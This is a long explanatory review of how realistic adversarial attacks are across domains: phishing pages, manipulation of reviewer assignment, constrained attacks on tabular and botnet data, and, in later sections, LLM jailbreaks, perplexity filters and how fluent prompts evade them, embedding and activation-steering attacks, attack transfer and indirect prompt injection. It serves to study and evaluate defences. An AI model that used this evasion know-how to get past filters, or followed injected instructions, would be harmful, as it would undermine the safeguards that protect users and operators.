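Participants recognised 62% of the altered and real evasive pages overall. Typing errors made a page easier to recognise, while the other three alterations made no statistically significant difference. A new background changes far more of the screen than a misspelt word, yet almost nobody mentioned it. Any measure based on pixels would have wrongly ranked the background as the more noticeable change.

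People who recognised an altered page often did so because of faults that were there before the researchers changed anything. One participant thought that a page displayed too many competing brands, and another that Adobe would not require a login to view a document. Judging an alteration therefore requires knowing how suspicious people find the unaltered page, and Yuan and colleagues used a separate group of participants to measure this.

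People recognised the real evasive pages significantly more often than the ordinary phishing pages, but this result is harder to interpret. The evasive pages came from different criminals and covered only eight of the 15 brands. They may simply have been worse imitations. Yuan and colleagues could not be sure what the criminals had changed to evade the detector, or whether those changes made people suspicious.

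All participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people are in everyday browsing. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how well people detect phishing. Even so, participants missed about half of the ordinary phishing pages, and did slightly worse with brands whose websites they said they visited often. The researchers suspect overconfidence. One Wells Fargo customer, who had checked an account just before the study, judged a fake page to be legitimate.

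### Papers altered to choose their reviewers

Large academic conferences use software to match papers with reviewers. It compares the words in a submission with those in each reviewer's publications and favours the closest matches. In *No more Reviewer #2*, Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) tested whether authors could alter a paper to get or avoid a particular reviewer. They simulated reviewer assignment for a security conference with 165 reviewers, using 32 of its accepted papers.

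The reviewer-assignment software uses word counts as features, so changes to a paper can be measured in words added or removed. Gaining a reviewer who had narrowly missed being assigned typically took 704 such changes, and removing an assigned reviewer took 1,032, in papers that averaged 7,649 words. When an author could hide the changes in the file, almost every attack succeeded and the reader saw none of the changes.

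Eisenhofer and colleagues set limits on visible changes, such as 25 synonyms and 20 spelling mistakes per paper, and used only targets that needed at most 1,000 changed words. Changes to the visible wording alone then succeeded 41% of the time, rising to 67% when the limits were four times as generous. The plausibility requirement thus prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although the exact share depends on limits that the researchers chose.

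To check whether those limits were reasonable, the organisers asked 21 security researchers to review one paper each. Most were doctoral students, and seven had never written a review. Twelve received an altered paper and nine an original, without knowing that any had been altered. After each reviewer had submitted a short review, the organisers asked how likely it was that an automated system had manipulated the paper.

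The ratings for writing, organisation and references were similar for both groups. One participant thought an altered paper had probably been manipulated, but because of missing references and repetition, neither of which the attack had introduced. This participant had noticed the spelling mistakes and the computer-generated text while judging the writing, but did not take them as signs of manipulation. Two participants wrongly suspected an original paper.

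The study used only 12 altered papers, so the true detection rate could be as high as about a third. It also left out changes hidden in the file format, since a reader could not have seen them. But its two-stage design tests plausibility well, because participants first read the paper as a reviewer would and only then had a reason to look for tampering.

Spelling mistakes led people to conclude that a phishing page was fake, but the one participant known to have noticed them in a paper apparently put them down to poor writing. People noticed the mistakes in both settings, so neither change was imperceptible, but only the paper remained plausible. An author accused of manipulation can also claim that a misspelling was an accident. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that nobody could make this excuse for text hidden in the file.

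A later experiment also found that people noticed faults without suspecting an attack. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) concerns an author who colludes with a reviewer by rewriting an abstract to resemble the reviewer's publications. In the experiment, 58 people with reviewing experience, who did not know the study's purpose, each skimmed two papers. Some of the papers had an abstract altered in this way, and the others had one that a language model had only paraphrased.

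Participants judged 24.2% of the altered abstracts inconsistent with the rest of the paper, against 6.3% of the paraphrased ones. They also complained about writing style about three times as often for the altered abstracts. No participant suggested bad faith, but nobody had asked them about manipulation, and they might have noticed it if warned. Reviewers would probably notice a problem less often than the participants did, because the study's questions directed attention to the abstract and nobody had polished the altered versions by hand.

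Some reviewers rely on language models, so authors now have a reason to try to influence the reviewer as well as the reviewer assignment. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an attack that repeatedly revised a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments, without changing the scientific evidence. The attack raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested OCR as a defence. It stopped every attack that relied on hidden text or look-alike letters, but it took 56 seconds per paper instead of 0.14 and did not stop attacks that changed the wording. The 2024 study recommends measures that do not depend on recognising an altered paper, such as requiring reviewers to list more of their publications and adding some randomness to the assignment. The conference platform has since introduced safeguards based on the study's findings.

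## Tables and network traffic, where the rules can be written down

Many of the rules that hold for real records in a table, such as loan applications or network logs, are simple enough to write as formulas. Researchers can therefore change feature vectors directly and accept only those that satisfy the formulas. This check is often easier than running an altered program to see whether it still works, or showing people a fake web page to see whether it looks genuine. These constrained feature-space attacks limit how the numbers can change but don't require editing real objects.

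Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* that with written rules, one attack can be used on loans, network traffic and web addresses by changing only the list of rules. That list becomes part of Ω, the limits on the vector itself. Editing real objects instead guarantees a real result, but someone has to devise a set of edits for every domain, and making and checking the objects takes more computation than changing vectors.

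### The rules for one loan application

In their review of 53 studies of attacks on tables, Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish fields that an attacker cannot change, limits on a single field, and dependencies between fields. An invented application contains all of these:

| Field | Value | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 4 May 1985 | Fixed |
| Monthly interest rate | 1% | Fixed, because the lender sets it |
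| Employed, self-employed, unemployed | 1, 0, 0 | Exactly one of the three is 1 |
| Yearly income | 40,000 euros | Not negative |
| Loan amount | 10,000 euros | A whole number from 1,000 to 40,000, and at most half the yearly income |
| Term | 36 months | 36 or 60 |
| Mortgage, card debt, total debt | 90,000, 2,000 and 92,000 euros | The first two add up to the third |
| Monthly instalment | 332.14 euros | Follows from the loan amount, rate and term |

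The last rule is one that Simonetto and colleagues used for data from Lending Club, a US lender. If *L* is the loan amount, *R* the monthly interest rate and *T* the number of months, the instalment is

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

If an attacker lowers only the instalment, by one euro, the L2 norm of the change is 1, but the record becomes impossible because a loan on these terms costs 332.14 euros a month. If the attacker instead asks for 12,000 euros and the instalment rises to 398.57 euros, every rule still holds, although the L2 norm is about 2,001. Any L2 bound loose enough to allow the second change also allows the first.

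Categories also make it hard to set a single limit on the L2 norm of a change. If the loan amount is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, asking for 2,000 euros more is a change of about 0.05. Switching from employed to self-employed turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, which always gives an L2 norm of 1.41. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* points out that a single limit therefore either severely restricts changes of category or allows very large changes to the numbers.

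A record that breaks a rule may never reach the model. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes systems that hold back such inputs and return a rejection. A bank may also calculate some fields itself using secret methods, so an applicant who changes one answer may be unable to predict the complete record.

### Turning rules into penalties

Simonetto and colleagues designed a small rule language in 2021. A rule can compare two quantities built from fields and constants with ordinary arithmetic, restrict a field to a list of values, or join other rules with "and" or "or". It can also refer to a field's value before the attack, for example to stop a count from falling.

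Each rule has a penalty, which is 0 when a record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For the total debt, the penalty is the difference between the stated total and the sum of the two debts, so a total that is one euro short has a penalty of 1. For the limit on the loan amount, the penalty is max(0, loan − income/2). The penalties of rules joined by "and" add up, while for rules joined by "or" only the smallest counts.

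Two attacks use these penalties. C-PGD adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), an image attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. It looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\; \ell\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x+\delta, \omega)$$

where *h* is the model's score and ℓ measures how far that score is from the correct label *y*. The other attack, MoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm, which makes many variations of a record and keeps the best. It judges them by the model's score, the distance from the original and the total penalty, and needs no gradient.

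Simonetto and colleagues tried both attacks on neural networks that assess loans and detect botnet traffic, which comes from infected computers under a criminal's control. They also ran ordinary PGD, alone and followed by a solver that looked for a nearby record that obeyed the rules. The table shows how often each attack found an altered record of each kind:

| Data | Attack | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Does both |
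|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then solver | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Botnet | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet | PGD, then solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet | C-PGD | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Botnet | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary PGD fooled the botnet detector every time, but always with records that broke the rules. Once the solver had repaired these records, the detector classified every one correctly. PGD's results could therefore make the detector look either defenceless or safe, depending on whether the impossible records were counted. MoEvA2 found a rule-abiding attack for every botnet record, so PGD failed because of how it searched. C-PGD did no better on this data, apparently because the 360 rules pulled its steps in conflicting directions.

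The same study tested two defences. One was adversarial training on MoEvA2's own examples. The other added new fields and rules to the data. The table gives MoEvA2's success rates against the neural networks and against random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees:

| Model | No defence | Adversarial training | Extra fields and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 97.5% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
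| Botnet, neural network | 100% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Loans, random forest | 41.5% | 3.9% | 19.7% |
| Botnet, random forest | 5.4% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| Malware, random forest | 39.3% | 37.7% | 28.5% |
| Phishing addresses, random forest | 31.9% | 22.1% | 21.0% |

Adversarial training almost stopped the attack on the botnet detector but barely helped the malware detector. The training examples also had to come from a strong attack. When they came from C-PGD, a weaker one, MoEvA2 still succeeded on 94.9% of the loans.

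The other defence adds fields that each record whether exactly one of two existing fields is at or above its average, and a new rule requires each added field to be correct. The rule excludes no real application, because the bank's software would always fill in these fields correctly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from MoEvA2's difficulty in keeping the new fields consistent, which someone submitting real applications would not have.

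### Adding connections to a network log

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, had prepared the botnet data for their own attack, designed to obey the rules at every step. They summarised traffic from a Czech university in one-minute windows, using 756 features. These include the total, smallest and largest number of bytes sent per connection on each port (a number that indicates which service a connection uses). They assumed that an attacker with an infected computer could add connections but not remove any or edit the log, and could change only 432 of the features.

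FENCE groups features that have to change together into families. At each step it finds the feature with the largest gradient, changes the main feature in its family and recalculates the rest. If it adds packets on one port, for example, it updates the total number of bytes and, if necessary, the smallest and largest values. It also keeps each packet within the 1,500-byte limit.

The attack succeeded on 99% of the botnet records at an L2 distance of 16. In one example, it needed only 12 extra connections on port 443, which secure websites use. The log entry for this example shows 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, sent over about seven minutes.

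This entry is closer to a real object than a bare vector is, because it specifies the traffic the attacker would send, but Chernikova and Oprea do not report sending it. The entry shows no packets coming back, although the receiver in an ordinary TCP connection acknowledges the data it gets. An analyst might find this odd, but one of the original log entries in the paper has no replies either.

Chernikova and Oprea also attacked a classifier for malicious web domains, using features that a company had extracted from its logs. Carlini and Wagner's image attack, which ignored the rules, succeeded 98% of the time. In one of its altered records, a single address makes 233.56 connections to a domain, but the average per address is 59.94. These numbers should be equal because there is only one address. When Chernikova and Oprea corrected such fields after the attack, only 2 of 412 records still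 fooled the classifier, whereas FENCE succeeded 98.3% of the time.

Their corrected version of that record changes the average to 233.56, which satisfies the rule, but no address can make 233.56 connections. None of the rules listed in the paper requires a count to be a whole number. In another record, FENCE itself raises the age of a domain's registration from 349 to 3,616. If these are days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this burden and suggest treating the field as fixed if the burden is too great.

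Adversarial training reduced FENCE's success rate against the domain classifier to 16.5%. The training examples were also generated with FENCE, so this result does not show how well the classifier would withstand a different attack.

### Robustness when impossible records do not count

TabularBench tests more than 200 models on five kinds of data: loans, botnet traffic, Windows malware, phishing URLs and the survival of intensive-care patients. Its main attack combines an improved version of C-PGD with MoEvA2. If an altered record breaks a rule, the attack counts as a failure, and the model is scored on its correct answer to the original record.

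The next table shows each model's accuracy on the records an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses. TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN and STG are neural networks for tabular data.

| Data and model | No attack | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0% |
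| Phishing addresses, RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| Phishing addresses, STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| Phishing addresses, RLN with adversarial training | 95.2% | 56.6% | 56.2% |

Attacking the loan model without enforcing the rules left its measured accuracy unchanged, while an attack enforcing them succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the loans that the model had classified correctly.

Testing with an attack that ignores the rules can also lead someone to choose the wrong model. Under that attack, RLN detects phishing addresses much more reliably than STG, and adversarial training makes RLN worse. When the attack follows the rules, STG is more reliable than RLN, and adversarial training improves RLN.

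The malware models lost almost no accuracy to either attack, and Simonetto and colleagues call them completely robust. But these models use 24,222 features, so the search may have been too limited to find their weaknesses. In the 2021 study, MoEvA2 had fooled a random forest on malware data 39.3% of the time.

### What would give an altered record away

People don't read a loan record the way they look at a photograph, so researchers have to decide what "imperceptible" means for such records. Many have kept the standard used for images, which is closeness to the original. TabularBench, for example, normally limits changes to an L2 distance of 0.5. This standard makes sense if a bank can compare the record with an earlier version, but a clerk who receives a new application has no earlier version to check it against.

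A clerk is more likely to notice fields that do not fit together. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant who reports a slightly higher income, which may leave their risk category unchanged but may no longer match their job or expenses. Judging by titles and abstracts, 23 of the 53 studies they reviewed focused on whether altered records could exist, and only one focused on plausibility.

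In that study, Ballet and colleagues (2019) weighted each field by how closely it is related to the outcome the model predicts, so changes to heavily weighted fields count as larger. This reasonably captures what an expert would notice if experts concentrate on the fields that matter most to the decision, but they might instead check whatever is easiest to verify, such as an employer's name. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested such measures against human judgement or compared them with one another, so they saw no clear reason to choose one and kept the L2 norm.

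A bank could also use software to compare a new record with all the records it already has. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* describes an attack designed to pass this kind of check. The attack uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. It changes those numbers and then rebuilds the record, which should keep the altered record similar to real ones.

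To identify outliers, the study measures how far a compressed record is from the centre of the training data, allowing for how widely the data vary in each direction. It then calculates

$$\text{in-distribution success rate} = \text{attack success rate} \times (1 - \text{outlier rate})$$

Against one neural network, the results were:

| Data | Attack | Success | Outliers | In-distribution success |
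|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Fast gradient sign method | 94.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Phishing | Autoencoder | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| Adult census records | Fast gradient sign method | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Adult census records | Autoencoder | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| German credit records | PGD | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% |
| German credit records | Autoencoder | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The autoencoder attack did badly on the German data because 1,000 records were too few to train the autoencoder well.

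The outlier test may favour this attack, because the autoencoder that produces the altered records also supplies the compressed numbers used to judge them. Multiplying the two rates is correct only if outliers are equally common among successful and failed attempts. For the autoencoder attack on the census records, the share of attempts that succeeded without producing an outlier could be anywhere from 34.5% to 51%.

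The cut-off is questionable too. The printed formula compares the distance with a number that the standard test applies to the distance squared. For records compressed to 16 numbers, the outlier threshold is a distance of 5.1 under the standard test but 26.3 under the printed formula. If the experiments followed the printed formula, they probably missed many outliers.

Fitting the data is different from obeying the rules. An application whose total debt is one euro less than the sum of its listed debts would look statistically normal, while a real applicant with unusual finances could be an outlier without breaking any rule.

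None of these measures shows whether the correct label has stayed the same. The Lending Club data consist of loans the company approved, labelled by whether the borrower repaid. If an attacker changes a 10,000-euro loan to 12,000 euros, nobody can know whether the borrower would have repaid the larger loan, because it was never made. The experiments assume the label is unchanged.

### AURORA's discount for unrealistic records

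Instead of simply accepting or rejecting altered records, a tester could give the less realistic ones less weight. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, do this in AURORA, an open-source testing tool. It measures how far an altered record is from its original by combining the distance between rescaled numerical fields with the number of 0s and 1s that changed in the categories. Records up to a threshold count in full. Beyond it their weight falls, reaching a tenth at twice the threshold and continuing to fall after that. The threshold is

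$$\text{Threshold} = 2C + \sum_{j} \left|\text{median}(X_j)\right|$$

where *C* is the number of categorical fields and the sum runs over the numerical fields. The factor of 2 is there because switching from one category to another changes two digits.

Silva and colleagues tested a network-intrusion detector that used two categorical fields, the protocol and the state of the connection, and two numerical ones. The categories accounted for 4.00 of the distance threshold of about 4.03, so an attack could replace both categories without having its results discounted. One attack adapted to tables had a typical distance of exactly 4.0, and its results counted in full.

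The formula does not account for whether the new categories can occur together. For example, a TCP connection can end with a reset, but UDP has no resets. Silva and colleagues suggest that future work add rules linking fields.

The allowance for numerical fields is also hard to justify. A median doesn't measure how much values vary, so a field whose values are usually near 0 adds almost nothing to the threshold even if some are much higher. An attack can also use the allowance for categories to change numbers. If both numerical fields run from 0 to 1, changing each by its full range gives a distance of only 1.41, so an attack that changes only those fields can never exceed the threshold.

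AURORA applies an extra penalty for invalid categories but, as the paper describes it, only above the threshold. A record that marks a connection as being in two states at once could differ from the original by just one digit, and it would then count in full.

The tool gives each model a robustness score from 0 to 100. Against attacks adapted to tables, the intrusion detector scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case. Against the original versions of those attacks, it scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case, even though one original attack put 247,739 in a field that can only be 0 or 1.

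The model looked safer when the attacks were less realistic, because AURORA counts an unrealistic success much like a failure. Silva and colleagues present the higher scores as a warning that users who test with unsuitable attacks may wrongly judge a model to be robust. The score of 13 is the informative one, and the discount did not affect it because the attacks that produced it stayed below the threshold.

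### What the written rules leave out

Simonetto and colleagues define the rules so that the vector of every real object satisfies them, but they do not claim that every vector that satisfies the rules belongs to a real object. The malware data in TabularBench, for example, have seven rules for 24,222 features. One rule requires the total number of imported functions to be consistent with the imports marked individually. The features also include the share of each possible byte value in a program, and satisfying all seven rules does not guarantee that a working program with those shares exists.

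Rules can also be too strict. For the loan data, TabularBench sets each field's limits to the lowest and highest values in the training set. A real applicant with a higher income than anyone in that set would break a rule.

Missing rules can make a model look weaker than it is. Researchers can check for them by trying to turn a sample of the vectors that fool the model into real objects, for example by sending the corresponding traffic across a test network and comparing the resulting features with the intended ones. Rules that are too strict can make the model look safer than it is, but they are easier to find, because any real record that breaks a rule shows that the rule is wrong.

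## Prompts to language models and the question of readability

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or hacking. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer anyway. The attacker types the prompt, and usually nobody else reads it before the model does. The attacker therefore has little reason to make it look like something an ordinary user would write, and it can even be gibberish.

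The attacker does need an answer to the original request. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) require a jailbreak to keep the intent of that request, but they check this on the model's answer. Two of them labelled 2,000 answers by hand and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was both harmful and relevant to the request, regardless of how the prompt read to a person.

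Software may still inspect the prompt. A company can put a filter in front of its model to reject text that looks abnormal, and the usual measure of abnormality is perplexity.

### What perplexity measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates how likely each token is to come next. If it gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the perplexity is

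$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The film was great" the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 8 × 4, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Replacing "great" with a token 10,000 times less likely raises the perplexity to 40. The same replacement at the end of a 100-token text would raise it by only about 10%, so some filters calculate perplexity over short windows of text and use the highest value.

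Perplexity does not measure whether a text has kept its meaning, and it is also a poor guide to how well a text reads. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested it on 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles, using the language model GPT-2. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, while longer ones scored lower. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage 12 times ruined the text but cut the average perplexity from 412 to 4.84. In a related test, removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280. A few extreme passages inflate these averages, but a reader would rank the versions quite differently.

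Rare names, code and unfamiliar languages can also have high perplexity, even though the right reader understands them. Readability formulas instead estimate difficulty from features such as sentence length and word complexity, according to *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026).

### From gibberish to fluent prompts

The first widely studied automatic jailbreaks contained strings that no person would write. Nearly 90% of the strings from one method had a perplexity above 1,000, according to a 2023 measurement cited by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) in *Breaking the Assumptions*. Perplexity filters looked promising at first. Those tested in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) caught every optimised prompt but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. When the attack was modified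 to keep perplexity low, it often failed to produce harmful answers.

Readable variants followed within weeks. The text that *AutoDAN* (2023) added to a request had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts, so by this measure it looked more normal than a typical prompt. A perplexity filter would have had to reject over 90% of ordinary prompts to push the attack's success rate below 60%.

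Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, looked for a better signal. They collected 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 harmless ones chosen to have perplexities similar to those of the more fluent attacks. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random attack prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across six models from 2023 and 2024, whole-prompt perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51. That result follows from how they chose the harmless prompts and doesn't show how well a perplexity filter would work on normal traffic.

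Perplexity over short windows scored between 0.77 and 0.91 on the same prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's own detector scored between 0.82 and 0.91. It adds up the model's uncertainty about the next token as the prompt goes on, and raises an alarm if the uncertainty stays unusually high. Every attack in the test was an ordinary request followed by optimised text, so the detector had a change to find. A prompt that a person has written fluently throughout may contain no such change.

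Pratap and colleagues tested 100 jailbreak prompts of that kind, gathered from more than 40 public sources, on six open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. A perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 records, which cover the same 100 prompts on each model at five filter settings. This result is less surprising because the study defined its prompts as having perplexities in the range of ordinary text.

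The prompts were not especially effective, either. Four of the six models refused all 100 without the filter. Another, Phi-4, complied with 24% of them, but only 11% when the filter was added. The filter flagged nothing, so it cannot have caused this drop, and compliance rates evidently vary a good deal for other reasons. This makes it hard to interpret the study's finding that another defence raised Phi-4's rate to 38%.

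### Improbable text as an explicit limit

Boreiko and colleagues turned perplexity into a rule for the attacker, much as a norm bound is for images. They wanted a measure that would be the same for every model under attack, so they used simple counts instead of a neural network. In a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code, they counted how often each token followed each other token. If *C* stands for these counts, the probability of token *b* after token *a* is roughly

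$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a, b)}{C(a)}$$

with a small correction so that pairs missing from the data do not get a probability of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven such pairs, and its perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

A prompt breaks the rule if any window reaches 38,276, a threshold that lets 99.9% of genuine text through. Unlike a norm bound, the rule doesn't compare the prompt with an original. In that respect it resembles plausibility, but software does the judging.

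The filter is a very loose substitute for a human reader. "The end of the day of the first of the" contains only common word pairs but means nothing. Boreiko and colleagues did not ask anyone whether the permitted prompts looked natural. This hardly matters for a direct prompt, because the text only has to get past the filter.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five published attack methods on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. Two of the methods originally ignored fluency, and the filter stopped almost all of their prompts. The researchers then adapted all five to pass the filter. The most successful method, one of the two that had ignored fluency, still got harmful answers 82% of the time on average, compared with 89% without the filter. The other of those two fell from 28% to 24%. The three methods designed to produce more natural text succeeded only 10% to 19% of the time with the filter.

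Someone who tested the filter only against the original attacks would have concluded that it stopped the strongest one almost completely. The filter still made attacks harder, and a stricter threshold helped more. In a smaller test with 50 requests on one Llama 2 model, a threshold that rejected 5% of genuine text held the best attack's success rate to about 25%.

The filter rejects text in some languages far more often than in others. The standard threshold rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in their original English, but 29% of them in German translation, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish. A Finnish speaker can easily read a plain Finnish sentence even if its score is past the threshold. Boreiko and colleagues attribute the differences largely to how complex a language's word forms are. But Russian, which they class as complex, had a rejection rate of only 1%, so another factor must also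 matter, perhaps how the software splits each language into tokens.

Boreiko and colleagues also compared a limit based on their counts with one based on perplexity calculated by Llama 2 itself. The best attack succeeded 62% of the time under either limit, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation under the Llama 2 limit. They argue that computationally demanding tests give a false sense of security, because researchers may give up before finding attacks that exist.

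### Vectors that match no prompt

All of these attacks produce text that someone could type. Researchers also use embedding-space attacks, which shift the vectors that represent tokens, whereas token-space attacks choose tokens from the model's vocabulary.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) sets out the two kinds of limit formally. In token space, the attacker may add any sequence of *m* tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and *m* = 20, that gives about 10⁹⁰ possibilities, far too many to try. In embedding space, each token's vector *E*(*v*) may move anywhere within a small distance:

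$$\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon$$

This norm bound makes the search much easier, but the resulting vectors generally correspond to no tokens, as *MixAT* (2025) notes.

Rounding shifted embeddings to the nearest real tokens can undo the attack entirely, unlike rounding pixel values. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that this rounding recovered the original tokens every time on several tasks. There is therefore no altered text for a reader to perceive, although the paper describes the perturbations as largely imperceptible at the token level.

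The same gap exists in a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes. Researchers can "steer" a model by adding a vector to its activations, for example to stop it from refusing requests. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* whether any prompt could produce the same activations without steering.

Mishra and colleagues proved that almost certainly no prompt can reproduce a steered activation. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of them. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other is an analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability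 zero, and they showed that this one is not zero everywhere.

They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small models. Their method recovered every prompt from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token each time. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, and the model behaved normally when given that text.

The theorem covers only exact matches and ignores rounding, although a test on a heavily rounded model gave the same result. A prompt might still come close to the steered activations, or get a harmful answer through different activations, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge. The result means that a successful attack on a model's activations is not evidence that someone who can only type prompts could do the same, but it does not show that the model is safe from prompts.

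The right constraint depends on the attacker's access. For someone using a chatbot over the internet, a shifted embedding is as useless as an email with 2.3 uses of "prize". But anyone who has downloaded an open model can change its internal numbers directly, and has no need of a matching prompt. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies this as a real danger, since such a person could extract hazardous knowledge from the model. (Some developers also train models on shifted embeddings as a defence.)

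### Which attacks carry over to other models

An attacker who has no access to the internals of a commercial model may develop an attack on an open model and hope that it transfers to the commercial one. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, October 2025) proposed that attacks on the input data can transfer between models, but that attacks on internal representations transfer only if the models' representations are closely aligned.

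Their proof uses two networks that always give the same output but represent the input differently. The first turns an input *x* into a vector φ(*x*) and computes the score *w* · φ(*x*). The second uses the vector *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix, and the two changes cancel out. Altering *x* therefore has the same effect on both networks. Adding δ to the internal vector changes the scores by different amounts:

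$$\text{first network: } w \cdot \delta \qquad\qquad \text{second network: } w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

Suppose one network stores two numbers and uses only the first as its score. A second network stores the same numbers in reverse order and uses only the last. Lowering the first stored number by 1 in each network lowers the first network's score by 1 and leaves the second network's score unchanged.

If *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the attack pushes the second network's score in the wrong direction half the time. Its average effect, ignoring direction, is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the effect on the first network. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common length in language models, that is 1.2%. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues concede, so they also ran experiments:

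| Models | Attack on the data | Attack on representations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten image classifiers, identical except for their random starting point | Changed pixels: similar or slightly lower success on other models | Changed inner layers: much lower success on other models, with some transfer from the first layer |
| Eight language models in three groups | Not run; an earlier study had found that text transfers | 80 optimised embeddings before the request: almost no effect on other models |
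| 13 versions of one Llama model | Not run | 80 optimised embeddings: consistent transfer |
| 16 models that take images and text | Text optimised on two models: 0% to 100% success on the other 14 | Images: no transfer in earlier studies |

The third row supports the condition about alignment. Gupta and colleagues made these models by further training one model on three datasets. The cosine similarity between the representations of any two of them was above 0.9, while for independently developed models it was below 0.05. A second similarity measure separated the two groups less clearly, because some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99.

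The evidence for language models is weaker than it may appear from the table. The embedding attacks varied a lot in strength between runs, even on the model they were designed for. The comparison with text also relies on an earlier study of different models.

The last row depends on a debatable classification. Gupta and colleagues count an image as data when it goes into an image classifier, but treat it as more like a change to the representation when it goes into a language model through an adapter, which converts images into the model's internal vectors. That would explain why altered images had failed to transfer between such models, but a user can upload an image as easily as type a sentence. Other studies have found images that do transfer, though with different kinds of change or less ambitious aims. Whether an attacker can submit an input is therefore a separate question from whether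 it transfers, even if text meets both conditions and a shifted embedding usually meets neither.

### When other people read the text

An AI agent that handles someone's email or edits their code also reads text written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, a stranger puts instructions for the agent into an email, web page or file. The victim here is the person using the agent, who may open the same document. Reviewers of a paper are in a similar position. Li and colleagues report that the 2026 policy of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct.

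An attacker who does not hide the instructions has to make them look as if they belong in the document. Gibberish in an invoice could make the recipient suspicious, as could a fluent paragraph addressed to an AI assistant, but a perplexity filter could flag only the gibberish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested such filters on emails and predicts that they will work only against text that people cannot interpret. It also notes that they can falsely flag code, web addresses and mathematics.

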